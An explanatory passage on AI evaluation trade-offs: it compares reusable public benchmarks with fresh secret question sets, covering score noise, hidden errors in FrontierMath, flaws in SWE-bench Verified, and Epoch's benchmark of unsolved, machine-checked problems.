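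A fixed public benchmark costs almost nothing to reuse. A university group can run it without asking permission and compare a new model's score with scores from three years ago. If each model gets fresh questions instead, one may get an easier set. At scores near 80 per cent, this chance difference typically shifts the gap between two models by about half a point when each answers 10,000 questions, but by about eight points when each answers 50. The auditor can avoid most of this shift by testing both models on the same new questions, as long as the older model is still available.

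Secrecy can also hide mistakes. Epoch's 2026 update addressed errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Outsiders couldn't have found most of those errors because they couldn't see the problems. Publication doesn't guarantee that flaws are caught early, since SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI reported its flaws. But publishing retired questions lets other people check the answers and the scores based on them.

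A fixed public test is good enough for a researcher who wants a quick comparison and will be skeptical of small differences in scores. Fresh questions are worth the money when a hospital is about to buy the model or a regulator is about to approve it, because the developer then has more to gain from knowing the questions in advance.

Epoch's benchmark of unsolved problems avoids some of the burden of secrecy. The questions are public, but nobody has an answer to leak, and a program checks any proposed solution. Once somebody solves a problem, Epoch publishes the result and removes the problem from the benchmark. This works only where a program can verify an answer that nobody knew beforehand, so it suits some parts of mathematics much better than medical advice.
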